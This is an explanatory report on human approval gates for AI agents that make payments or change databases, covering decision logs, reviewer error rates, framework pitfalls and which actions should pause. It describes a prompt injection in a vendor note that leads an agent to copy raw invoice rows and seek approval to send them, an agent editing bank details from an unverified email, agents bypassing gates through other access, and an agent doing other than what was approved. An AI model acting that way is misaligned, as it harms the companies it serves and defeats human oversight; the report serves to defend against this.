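# Human approval of high-risk actions by AI agents: pause points, decision logs and whether reviewers can use them

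## What a pause point is and what the reviewer is asked to decide

Human approval of high-risk actions is a way to control AI agents that can spend money or change computer systems. The software lets the agent work alone through the ordinary steps of a task, pauses it just before a step that could do serious harm, and continues only if a person approves. That person normally sees a description of the proposed action and a record of what the agent has done so far. The control is worth having only if reviewers can use this information to tell bad actions from good ones in the time they have.

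An agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over many steps. A tool is software that the model operates by writing a request (a "tool call"), for example to look up an invoice, run a database query or send a payment. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, says there is no consensus on how to define an agent. It instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

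A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the end. The decision log of a run records, in time order, which tools the agent called, with which arguments (the values it filled in, such as an amount or an account number), what the tools returned, and what reasons the agent gave. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds the model, describes logs of every model invocation, tool call and decision branch, together with traces that link each action to the earlier events behind it. A plain list in time order lacks those links, so the reader has to work them out.

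A pause point is a step at which the agent's run stops and continues only if a person, the reviewer, authorises it. The model still chooses the action. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, a support agent may decide to cancel a customer's order, but the cancellation waits until a person approves or rejects it. Many designs also let the reviewer edit the action. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), a design for storing approvals inside the workflow itself, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject the action.

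Pause points have no settled name. Developers often draw an agent's workflow as a graph, with steps as nodes and arrows between them, and a pause point is one of those nodes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "human nodes" for points where the graph saves its state and waits. *Agentproof* (2026), a method for checking such graphs before they run, gives the step the type HUMAN and looks for any path that reaches a sensitive tool without passing through a HUMAN node. "Clearing node" is another possible name, but it is not an established term. It is also confusing in payments, where Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Unpacking clearing and settlement* uses "clearing" for the stage at which financial institutions send each other payment messages through a network.

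Vendors use different terms for a pause point. LangChain, which makes a widely used library for building agents, uses "interrupt"; Elastic uses "human approval gate"; Oracle's *Keep humans in control of AI-generated content* introduces a "Human Approval Node". "Human in the loop" is the most common phrase and the least precise. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* uses it both for approving a payment and for asking the user to fill in missing information, and only the first is a pause point as this report uses the term.

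### An invented example

The log below is invented. A company has told its accounts-payable agent, "Pay the approved supplier invoices that fall due this week." The agent has made nine entries and stopped at the tenth.

| Entry | Tool call | Result, or reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List approved invoices due this week | One: INV-2207, Northfield Packaging, £18,450 |
| 2 | Search mailbox for "Northfield Packaging" | Two emails: one attaches the invoice, one announces a change of bank and gives an account ending 4471 |
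| 3 | Update supplier record: account ending 4471 | Saved. Reason: "Supplier has changed banks" |
| 4 | Fetch purchase order | 600 cartons, £18,450 |
| 5 | Fetch delivery note | 600 cartons received |
| 6 | Compare invoice, order and delivery | All agree |
| 7 | Search for earlier payments of INV-2207 | None |
| 8 | Fetch supplier record | Northfield Packaging, active, account ending 4471 |
| 9 | Check balance | Sufficient |
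| 10 | **Waiting for approval:** pay Northfield Packaging £18,450, account ending 4471 | Reason: "Invoice matched. Account agrees with supplier record" |

Entry 10 looks fine, but the reviewer can't tell from the log whether the account number belongs to the supplier. The supplier is real, the amount matches the order, the goods arrived, and the account number matches the company's records. However, the agent put that number in the records at entry 3 because of an email. The email may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, or it may come from a thief who knows that an invoice is due.

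To find this, the reviewer has to read back from the pause. They take each value in the pending action that would do damage if it were wrong, and trace it to the entry where it first appears. The amount goes back to entry 1, and the purchase order at entry 4 confirms it. The account number goes back to entry 8, which looks like a good source, but checking who last wrote to that record leads to entry 3, and from there to the email at entry 2. Someone reading forwards passes the email before knowing that it matters, then sees several reassuring checks on everything except the account. A careful person would probably catch the problem either way in ten entries, but I would not count on that in two hundred, and designers should not rely on it either.

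An item's lineage is the record of where it came from. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, track lineage with a cautious rule. Whenever an agent writes a new file, the file inherits the lineage of everything the agent read to write it, whether or not each input ended up in the text. From entry 3 onwards, such a rule would include the email in the supplier record's lineage.

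In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name does not show that the file contains raw rows. Hossain and colleagues separate local violations, which are visible in the proposed call and its arguments (a transfer to a prohibited recipient, for example), from cumulative violations, which a reviewer can detect only by relating the call to earlier steps. Displaying the pending action more clearly helps only with local violations. A prompt that contains the proposed action but no history has the same problem, and AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop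 for critical decisions* lists this among its anti-patterns, as "turning review into a formality".

### Three questions in one decision

The reviewer presses one button but answers three questions, and each calls for a different comparison.

To decide whether an action is permitted, the reviewer compares it with standing rules on whether the agent may use the payment tool, which payees are approved and how large a payment can be. The action in the invented log is permitted. Software can often make this check without a person.

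*Is it what was asked for?* The reviewer now compares the proposed action with the instruction. If the agent had proposed paying a Northfield invoice due next month, the payment might break no rule and still be something nobody requested. Entry 10 passes this test too. The reviewer needs the instruction's original wording to apply the test, and at a large company someone else may have written the instruction.

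The reviewer has to decide whether the log supports the claims that the payment depends on: that the company owes the money, that nobody has paid it yet, and that the account belongs to the supplier. The log supports the first two, but the only evidence in it for the third is one unconfirmed email. The reviewer should therefore refuse the payment, or hold it until someone has phoned the supplier on a number the company already had. The reviewer can refuse on this ground without believing that the email is a fraud.

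The questions can overlap. If the company has a rule that staff must confirm new bank details before the first payment, then entry 10 is also forbidden, as a cumulative violation. But rules don't cover every case, and the reviewer still has to answer the question about the record when no rule applies. The monitoring program that Hossain and colleagues built partly allows for this, because it can return "unknown" instead of "allowed" or "violation" when it cannot trace an item's lineage completely. The reviewer must also consider whether the source is reliable. The lineage of account 4471 is complete, but it ends in a source that nobody should rely on.

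The agent's stated reasons deserve less weight than the recorded calls. The reason "Account agrees with supplier record" is true but worthless as evidence. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, and Hossain and colleagues built their record from the calls the agent issued and left out its own explanation.

Approval of one thing should not count as approval of another. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a proposed standard for releasing documents that agents have produced, treats a check of a report's formulas and permission to send the report out as separate approvals of separate risks. It forbids using one as the other unless a policy explicitly allows it. In the payment case, a colleague who has confirmed that the cartons arrived has not approved the bank account.

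### Before, during and after

Approval happens before an action, monitoring during a run and audit afterwards, though all three may use the same log. With approval, the agent waits for a decision before acting. With monitoring, the agent keeps going while a person or program watches and can step in, so the outcome depends on the watcher noticing a problem in time. An auditor reviews finished runs and can find patterns that no single payment would reveal, but cannot stop a payment that has already been sent.

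Products mix these. Zhou and colleagues describe escalation triggers, which let the agent run freely until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, and then make it wait for a person. IMDA sets out a scale of human involvement. At one end, a person reviews and approves every action. In the middle, the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, for example before deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the other end, a person only observes, perhaps with an audit later. IMDA does not call for approval of every action because continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes unworkable at scale.

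Even a good audit trail does not replace a working approval because logs, as Bindschaedler and colleagues write, "describe past events; they do not authorize the next action". Their example is a log line reading "Alice approved", which does not show which version of the document Alice saw, which steps led up to it, or which policy applied at the time. The line may satisfy an auditor, but software that is about to execute an irreversible action must check whether Alice approved that particular action.

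### Maker and checker

Banks used a version of this control long before AI agents. Under the practice known as maker and checker, one person prepares a payment and a different person releases it, and the payment system blocks the same user from doing both. A mistake or theft then requires two people to fail instead of one. An agent that halts before paying takes the maker's place, and the reviewer takes the checker's. The control depends on the checker being independent of the maker. The invented log shows how that independence can be lost even with two parties involved, because the checker compares the payment with a supplier record that the maker has edited. Strictly applied, the principle would bar whoever prepares payments, human or not, from changing bank details. Agent software separates the two roles to varying degrees. Cloudflare publishes sample code for sensitive operations that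 waits for a set number of approvals and rejects a second one from the same user, but it does not stop the person who requested the action from being one of the approvers. AWS describes a confirmation prompt for agents whose user is also the approver, which checks the agent but not the user. Adding approvers does not solve this by itself, and banks have released wrong payments with several in place.

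### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can wrongly approve a bad action or wrongly reject an acceptable one. The unsafe approval rate is the share of bad actions that reviewers approve. The legitimate approval rate is the share of acceptable actions that they approve; the rest are wrongly rejected. Hossain and colleagues report both rates. The unsafe approval rate is not enough on its own, because a reviewer could bring it down to zero by rejecting everything.

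Neither rate is enough to predict the results of a day's reviews without the prevalence, which is the share of reviewed actions that are bad. The table shows results for a hypothetical reviewer who approves 30% of bad actions and 90% of good ones, given 1,000 actions at two levels of prevalence.

| | Half are bad | One in a hundred is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions approved | 150 | 3 |
| Bad actions rejected | 350 | 7 |
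| Good actions approved | 450 | 891 |
| Good actions rejected | 50 | 99 |
| Share of rejections that were right | 88% | 7% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but in the right-hand column about fourteen out of fifteen rejections hold up legitimate work, including payments people are waiting for. If *p* is the prevalence of unsafe actions, *u* the unsafe approval rate and *g* the legitimate approval rate, the share of rejections that are right is *p*(1 − *u*) divided by *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*). When *p* is small, wrongful rejections, the second term of the denominator, far outnumber correct ones.

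Overall accuracy also stops being useful when bad actions are rare. Someone who approves all 1,000 actions without reading them is right 50% of the time in the left-hand column and 99% of the time in the right-hand column, where the reviewer who reads them is right only 90% of the time. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, since a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, but a perfect reviewer would also reject only one action in a hundred if only one in a hundred were bad.

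The table assumes that the two rates stay fixed as bad actions become rare, which favors the reviewer. Half of the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues were bad, and they expect real deployments to differ. They write that habituation becomes the dominant risk where violations are rare. People who have approved many harmless requests in a row may stop looking, which would raise the unsafe approval rate. Testing this at a realistic prevalence would take many more decisions. Their study collected 120 decisions on bad requests for each version of the interface, and if one request in a hundred were bad, collecting as many would take 12,000 decisions per version.

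## How a run is stopped, approved and resumed

A pause point comes between the model's tool call and the software that carries it out. A program reads the call and, if a rule covers it, holds it until a person answers.

In an invented case, an online shop asks its infrastructure agent to remove an unused column from the orders table of its production database, the live one that takes customers' orders. As is common in infrastructure work, the agent first writes a plan, a file that lists the exact changes without making them, and then asks to apply it. This plan deletes the column and includes a note that the column is empty in all 4.1 million rows. The agent asks to apply the plan at 16:40 on a Friday.

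1. The software intercepts the call. LangChain's *Human in the loop* describes middleware, code between the model and its tools, that inspects what the model has written before any tool runs.
2. It classifies the call. A list names the tools that need approval, and a rule can also look at the arguments, so that a plan for a test database goes through and a plan for production waits. (Which actions belong on the list is a separate question.)
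3. It saves the state of the run.
4. It notifies a reviewer, here the database engineer on duty. The framework only hands the request back to the application, which has to put it in front of someone.
5. It records the verdict. The engineer approves at 09:10 on Monday.
6. It checks again. The change is due at 22:00 on Monday, when few customers are ordering. Just before then, the software compares the plan with the approved one and rereads the facts that the plan depends on.
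7. It executes the plan, if the check passes.
8. It logs what ran, what the database returned and which approval covered it.

Step 6 prevents the shop from losing data. At noon on Monday, another team releases a new shipping service that stores customs codes in the supposedly unused column, and by 22:00, 12,600 rows contain codes. The engineer was right to approve the plan that morning, but running it that evening would destroy data. Only counting the filled rows again reveals the problem, because the plan file still matches the approved version.

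### Surviving a wait of days

A run paused over a weekend has to survive any server restart. LangGraph, the part of LangChain's software that runs workflow graphs, saves the run's state to storage under an identifier called a thread ID. To resume, the application calls the graph with the same thread ID and the reviewer's answer. A different ID starts a new run with an empty state, so the application must keep the ID with the approval request. LangChain also offers in-memory storage, but only for testing, because a restart would erase the run.

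Cloudflare keeps the waiting task in a separate "Workflow" and says the wait can last for months or longer without an agent running. It has a second kind of pause for programs that the model writes itself. The software stops the program just before a marked tool call and keeps the request until the expiry time that the developer sets.

### Steps that run twice

After restoring the state, LangGraph restarts the whole node rather than continuing from the line where it stopped, so everything in the node before the pause runs again. If the shop's node opens a ticket in the change calendar and then asks for approval, it opens a second ticket when the run resumes on Monday. Repeating a payment this way would lose money. LangChain tells developers to put such actions after the pause, put them in a separate node, or make them idempotent, which means that doing them twice has the same result as doing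 them once, as with setting a ticket's status to "waiting".

The rule that decides whether to pause also runs again when the run resumes, and a badly written rule can override the reviewer's decision. LangChain warns that if the rule requires a pause the first time but not on resumption, the tool runs and the software ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. A rule as ordinary as "pause any change outside office hours" could cause this. A request made at 20:00 on Friday to delete the column would pause the run. If the engineer rejected it on Monday morning, during office hours, the rule would no longer require a pause and the tool would delete the column anyway.

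LangGraph can also apply an answer to the wrong question, because it matches answers to pauses by position when one node contains several. Suppose a node has two pauses, "Take a backup first?" and then "Delete the column?". If the code skips the backup question on resumption because a backup now exists, LangGraph applies the engineer's yes to the deletion instead. LangChain forbids skipping pauses this way, but the developer has to know the rule.

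When the model makes several tool calls in one turn, LangChain by default lists those that need review in one request, and the answers must be in the same order. For new agents, LangChain recommends a newer mode that gives each call its own ID and matches answers to calls by ID. But in this mode, if the application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the others can run while their requests still show as pending. If a reviewer then answers those requests again, the tools run twice.

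When a program written by the model resumes after an approval, Cloudflare runs it again from the start but takes the results of completed calls from a log instead of repeating them. The program therefore can't open a second ticket. However, the recorded results can be out of date. If the program counted zero filled rows on Friday, it gets zero again on Monday, even if rows have been filled since. LangGraph has a similar weakness, because its saved state keeps whatever earlier nodes read before the pause. LangChain advises rereading prices, stock levels and policies after a long wait, before any step that changes something.

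A crash just after execution is harder to handle. If the software sends a payment and crashes before recording it, a retry can send the payment again. The receiving system has to catch the duplicate, for example by accepting each payment reference only once.

### What a timeout should do

LangGraph waits indefinitely for approval by default. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* treats this as an anti-pattern because agents stall when reviewers are away. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims waits seven days, then stops with an error. Another Cloudflare sample schedules a reminder after four hours and escalation to a manager after 24. Both count elapsed hours. For the shop's request, the reminder would go out at 20:40 on Friday and the escalation on Saturday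 afternoon, so a team that does not work weekends should count working hours instead.

A reviewer's silence should never count as approval. For actions that pay money or delete data, the safe default is nearly always to refuse. But refusing can also do harm. If an agent requests more disk space for an online shop's database that will be full by midnight, and the request expires, the shop goes offline. A team has to choose the default for each kind of action in advance, and it needs a second person on call for cases where neither approving nor refusing by default is safe.

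*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes a more formal scheme. It is a single-author draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, and has no standing as a standard. A waiting session is in a named "pending" state, and the software contacts an ordered list of reviewers. When the time runs out, the software applies a preconfigured outcome, and if nobody on the list has answered, it suspends or ends the session.

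### What the reviewer can answer

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. It found runtime approval, its term for a pause point, in 15 of the products but only five of the papers. The survey relied on public documentation, and many of the products are coding tools, so these proportions may not hold for payment systems.

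The table lists the kinds of answer they found. The warning about remembered answers is also theirs, but the other weaknesses follow from how each option works.

| Options | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or deny | Quick, and leaves the action as proposed | A bare denial tells the agent nothing about what was wrong |
| Allow or deny, and remember the answer | Fewer questions | One click also permits later actions that nobody has seen |
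| Approve, edit or reject | The reviewer can correct a wrong value | Nobody else has read the corrected action |
| Approve with comments | The agent can revise its plan | The agent may misread the comment |
| Tiers: allow, warn, require step-up, deny | More effort goes to riskier actions | A wrongly classified action gets the wrong treatment |

Remembered answers, which apply a reviewer's decision to later actions, were the most common kind in products. They suit reading files or running tests. For payments they defeat the purpose of review, because the reviewer approves future payments without knowing the amounts or recipients.

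Editing saves a round trip when the agent has mistyped a date, but it also changes who is responsible for the action. A checker who changes the amount on a payment becomes its maker, which leaves the payment without a checker. Automatic checks can also miss the edit. In AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an employee asks an agent for three days' leave. The agent checks the request against a balance of five days and returns it for review, and the employee changes it to 100 days. The agent never checks the new figure, so the leave system has to reject it. In a payment system, the simplest rule is to treat an edit as a new request and send it to someone else.

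LangChain advises keeping edits small, because a heavily altered call may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times. By default, its middleware adds a note telling the model that a person replaced the call. LangChain also warns against using the fourth answer, "respond", to reject an action. That answer is meant for tools that put a question to a person, and the model receives the reply as the result of a successful call. If the engineer typed "No, leave the column alone" there instead of choosing "reject", the software would report to the agent that the deletion had worked.

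A step-up is a demand for stronger proof of identity at the moment of approval, such as a security key or a fingerprint. Wang and colleagues list "require step-up" among the tiers that administrators can set in the coding tool Cursor. A step-up makes it harder for a thief, or an agent that can operate the reviewer's browser, to approve an action, but it doesn't help the reviewer judge the action. Without a check like this, an approval record can easily name the wrong person. In Cloudflare's sample approval page, the "Approve" button sends the fixed name "admin", regardless of who presses it. The name is only a placeholder, but a developer who copied it would have a log that attributes every approval to "admin".

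### What an approval covers

Approval binding ties an approval to the exact action the reviewer saw. The software usually does this by computing a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the action's description changes. It stores the hash with the reviewer's verdict and computes it again just before executing the action. If the two hashes differ, it sends the action back to the reviewer for a new decision.

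| | Payment | Database change |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Exact amount and currency | Exact commands in the plan |
| Target | Recipient and account number | Database and table |
| Version | Invoice and supplier record as the reviewer saw them | Structure of the database when the agent made the plan |
| Expiry | For example, the end of the working day | For example, the end of one maintenance period |

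A material change to an action must void its approval. Suppose a reviewer approves a payment of £18,450 to Northfield Packaging, and the account number in the supplier record changes before the payment goes out. An approval tied only to the name, invoice and amount would still look valid, but the money would go to an account no one had approved.

Strict binding sends an action back to the reviewer after trivial changes if the fingerprint covers the time of the request or the wording of a comment. The reviewer then has more requests to read and less reason to read each closely. Designers should leave out fields that cannot affect the outcome and keep everything that can. If a plan is stored in a file, the fingerprint has to cover the file's contents, not just its name, because the contents can change while the name stays the same.

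Each approval should permit only one execution. The software should mark the approval as used when it executes the action, which also limits the damage if a resumed run repeats a step.

A timeout limits how long a request can wait for an answer, and an expiry limits how long an approval stays valid once given. The seven days in Cloudflare's sample are a timeout. Expiry matters little if the software acts as soon as a reviewer agrees, but it matters for the shop, where the engineer approves at 09:10 a change scheduled for 22:00. Even a one-day expiry would not have caught the customs codes, which arrived within three hours. Expiry limits the time in which the facts can change, but the software still has to check them.

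Many approval records could not be used to check whether an agent did what the reviewer approved. The audit table in Cloudflare's sample code stores the workflow's ID, the verdict, who gave it, when, and optionally why, but has no column for what was approved. An auditor would have to recover details such as the amount from the saved workflow, if it still exists. Wang's *Approval Laundering* (2026), a working draft, reports that the coding tool Claude Code sometimes did something other than what the user had approved.

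### Why the gate sits outside the agent

The weakest pause point is a sentence in the agent's instructions telling it to ask before acting. It works only if the model follows it, and hidden instructions in an email or a web page can cause the model to ignore it. Wang and colleagues found that 5 of the 14 products that let users write rules for the agent rely at least partly on the model to follow those rules.

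A pause in the surrounding code is stronger, because the model cannot skip it. It still fails if the agent has another way to reach the same system. If the shop's agent can run shell commands and has a database password that permits deletion, it can delete the column without calling the tool that pauses. Bugs in the pausing code can also let an action run without approval, as with the rule that discards a rejection.

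The remedy is to separate request, approval and execution in software, as banks have one person enter a transaction and another approve it. The shop could give the agent an account that can read the database but not change it, and have the agent submit plans to an approval service, where the engineer decides. A third program holds the only password that permits changes, and it executes a plan only if the approval service has a valid, unused approval for that plan. If the agent's framework wrongly continues after a rejection, the third program finds no approval and does not execute the plan.

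Parts of this design exist in current products. AWS recommends enforcing the approval rules at a gateway that every tool call must pass. Its "return of control" feature leaves execution to the application. For example, the agent prepares a leave request, and the application submits it after the user has reviewed it. When approvals are handled in a separate system, LangChain advises that the agent's software submit a job there, save the job's ID and pause. When someone resumes the run, the software should look up the job's status and treat the resume message only as a sign that the person has come back. If the job is still awaiting approval, the run pauses again. A changed request needs a new job, and an answer must not rewrite the original one.

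That last rule is hard to reconcile with the "edit" button in LangChain's own middleware, which lets a reviewer rewrite the pending call. The button is adequate for a draft email, but the stricter rule is better for a payment or a production database.

Sato would deny control to the application as well as the agent, so that neither could switch the gate off. While a decision is pending, Sato's controller blocks every change of state in the session, including changes unrelated to the action under review. This would stop an agent from editing a supplier record while the reviewer is reading it. LangChain's per-call mode, by contrast, immediately runs calls that need no approval, even if another call from the same turn is waiting. Sato's block would not have helped the shop, though, because the customs codes came from another team's service.

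### When the facts change during the wait

A designer might hope that the agent would notice the customs codes and withdraw its request. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested how language-model agents handle information that goes out of date. No human reviewer took part, and the "review step" in the experiments is the last page the agent sees before it submits its own work.

In one task, the agent had to book a clinic appointment in simulated office software. After the booking site showed a session's location, the software moved the session without announcing it. Claude Opus 5 completed the task in none of 16 cases when the last page showed nothing extra, and in 2 of 16 when the page showed a reminder to check, with a link to the original record. It followed the link only once. When the page showed the current location, Claude Opus 5 completed the task in 15 of 16 cases.

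The other task was to approve an insurance claim after the policy's payment limit had changed. Each model handled the same ten claims twice, once with the current policy shown again before approval and once without.

| Model | Policy not shown again | Current policy shown again |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

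Opus 5 looked up the policy again, unprompted, in all ten runs where the page did not show it. It had been less thorough with the clinic bookings, perhaps because the claims instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval and the clinic instructions contained no similar cue.

The samples are small, with one run per case in each condition. The clinic result is the best supported, because the advantage of showing the location over giving a reminder remained significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for all twelve of their tests (p = 0.003). Sonnet 5's improvement was significant in the test they had registered in advance (p = 0.008) but not after that correction (p = 0.078). Gemini's improvement was not significant even before the correction (p = 0.063).

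These results are reason enough not to leave the recheck to the agent. We can't tell from EnvOS whether people would also catch a change if the screen showed them the current value. For the shop, ordinary code can count the filled rows at 22:00 and run the plan only if the count is still zero.

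## Which actions should wait for a person

Harmful actions run without review if the list of actions that trigger a pause is too short, but if the list is too long, reviewers spend the day on harmless requests and have less time for the few that matter.

### Criteria and tiers

Most guidance starts from the size of the possible loss and whether anyone can undo the action. AWS and *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) both sort actions into tiers on these two grounds. Reversibility is a matter of degree. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents ask before acting, gives the example of an agent told to clean up a Downloads folder. The agent can move a file to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Undoing a database change by restoring last night's backup falls in between, because it loses today's orders.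 The ability to undo an action also helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

An action is more likely to be wrong when it is new or uncertain. A first payment to a new supplier has no history to compare it with, and the agent has to guess what an ambiguous instruction means. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* combines several criteria into one rule, under which an agent escalates if the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or it costs more than the agent's spending limit. Under this rule, even a routine email has to wait for a person, because it can't be unsent.

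People also care whether anyone asked for the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that software practitioners considered this along with whether the action was allowed and whether they could undo it. Whether the action was requested also had the largest effect of any feature in Pochampally's tests of ten models. When the instruction no longer requested the action, the models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate of acting by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65, although about half of the scenario pairs behind those two ranges also changed something else. The three people who labelled the scenarios were more flexible than the models about unrequested actions. All three agreed on only 79 of 156 scenarios, so a company can't assume that its staff agree on what needs permission.

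The criteria should apply to what an action does, whatever tool the agent uses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mouse click is a low-level operation but can confirm something destructive. A rule that pauses every shell command but no clicks would miss a click on "Delete project".

The examples in this table are invented.

| Tier | When it fits | Payments | Infrastructure |
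|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Small loss, easy to undo | Draft a payment | Read server logs |
| Act and notify | Moderate loss, and time to undo it | Schedule a known supplier's usual bill for tomorrow | Add a server within the budget |
| Ask | Large or permanent loss, or an unusual action | Pay into a new account | Delete a production column |
| Refuse | Nobody should authorise it | Pay a prohibited recipient | Erase the audit log |

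AWS uses the first three tiers and has software filter out policy violations before a reviewer sees them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* checks a list of forbidden actions first, then a list of permitted ones, and sends everything else to a person. That is a sensible default because an action nobody thought of will wait, but it creates work. Coarse categories cause the software to block safe actions, and somebody has to keep maintaining very fine ones.

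### A rule based on expected cost

The tiers don't specify how big a loss must be to count as "large". The rule below is this report's own and compares the expected cost of pausing with the expected cost of going ahead. Let *p* be the chance that the action is bad, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches a bad action, and *L* the loss a bad action would cause. Let *c* be the cost of one review, *f* the chance that the reviewer wrongly rejects a good action, and *r* the cost of that mistake. In the terms used earlier, *d* is one minus the unsafe approval rate and *f* is one minus the legitimate approval rate.

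Without a pause, the expected loss is *pL*. With a pause, the company pays for the review, still suffers the bad actions that the reviewer misses, and pays for wrongful rejections, which comes to *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fr*. Pausing is cheaper when

*p* · *d* · *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *r*

In this example, one action in 200 is bad (*p* = 0.5%) and a review costs $5. The reviewer wrongly rejects 12.5% of good actions, at a cost of $40 each. The right-hand side, the average cost of a pause, is then $9.98, about half of it from wrongful rejections. If the reviewer catches 67.5% of bad actions, the pause is worth its cost when a bad action would cause a loss above about $2,960. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, that threshold rises to about $14,670. The catch rates come from two experiments described in later sections, one on reading agent logs and one on noticing a dangerous action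 during work.

The criteria all fit into this rule. Size and reversibility determine *L*. If staff can reliably reverse a mistake for $200, *L* is $200 however large the transaction was. Novelty and uncertainty raise *p*. If one in twenty first payments to a new account is bad, and the other values stay as in the better case, the pause is worthwhile above about $290 instead of $2,960. A single spending limit for all payments is therefore a poor design.

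Simpler rules don't account for the reviewer's mistakes. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that an agent that knows its own chance of being right should escalate when that chance is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). This is the rule above with a reviewer who makes no mistakes. With the same assumed numbers, a pause would be worth its cost above $1,000. A company that set its limit this way would request many reviews that cost more than they save.

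*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) does account for the reliability of whoever is asked. In its model, a junior agent can hand a task to a senior one. At the last step, the junior should do so if its belief that it is right is below *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the senior's reliability, *γ* is the penalty for asking and *L* is the loss from a mistake. A senior who is less reliable than the junior is never worth asking. In approval, however, a reviewer who makes more mistakes than the agent can still be worth having, because the reviewer can only stop an action, and stopping a good action usually does far less harm than letting a bad one through.

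### What the rule leaves out

The easiest omission to fix is delay. The $5 covers only the reviewer's time, but the right-hand side should also include late fees and losses from outages during the wait, which can exceed the cost of the review.

Correlated errors are harder to deal with. The rule multiplies *p* by an average catch rate, which assumes the reviewer catches every kind of mistake equally well. But a forged supplier email that misleads the agent may mislead the reviewer too, so *d* may be lowest for the most expensive mistakes. Errors also spread from one action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed. If *a* is that share, *h* the basic harm per action and *β* the strength of the spread, the average cost per action is (1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1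 + *βa*). When *h* is above *c*, reviewing everything is cheapest. When it is below, the best share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), if that is less than 1. In the book's example, the harm is a third of the review cost, and it is cheapest to review about a fifth of actions, whereas it would be cheapest to review none if errors didn't spread.

A limit per action also misses small steps that add up. An agent that pays one supplier $2,000 ten times moves $20,000 without ever reaching a $2,960 limit. Limits need running totals by recipient, day and run. Even running totals would miss a cumulative violation that involves no money, such as copying private rows into a file that looks harmless.

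The rule also treats each request separately, although all requests draw on the same reviewer's attention. If extra requests make the reviewer less careful, each one lowers *d* for all the others, and the full burden of asking is greater than *c*.

### How often to check during a long task

In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) instead ask at which steps a user should check an agent's work so that the whole task takes the least time. They first watched eight people supervise agents. People who found an error at the end usually went back to the start, read forward to the first wrong step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

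The model makes four assumptions. Results are clearly right or wrong; the user doesn't know the task well and so reads from the beginning; an error spoils the steps after it; and once a user has verified a step, all earlier steps count as correct. Suppose the user last checked after step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(no error) · *B*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) · [*D* + *K* + *R* + *B*(*m* − 1)]

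The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *C* is the time to confirm the result, *D* is the time to read from step *i* + 1 to the error, *K* is the time to explain the correction, and *R* is the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*. *B* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. If every step succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of no error is *s* raised to the power *j* − *i*. A check always follows the last step, so the program starts there and works backwards to find the best place for each earlier check.

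Zhou, Roy and colleagues tested the resulting schedules on 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks during the task and once with a check only at the end, with an error in the same place both times. The intermediate checks reduced the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

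The timed comparison used only runs that contained an error. In a run without errors, extra checks only take time, so the saving would be smaller for a reliable agent. The model schedules fewer checks when the agent is more reliable. In a simulated 16-step task, it schedules them at nearly every step when the agent gets at most 70% of steps right, and only at the end when the agent gets 99% right.

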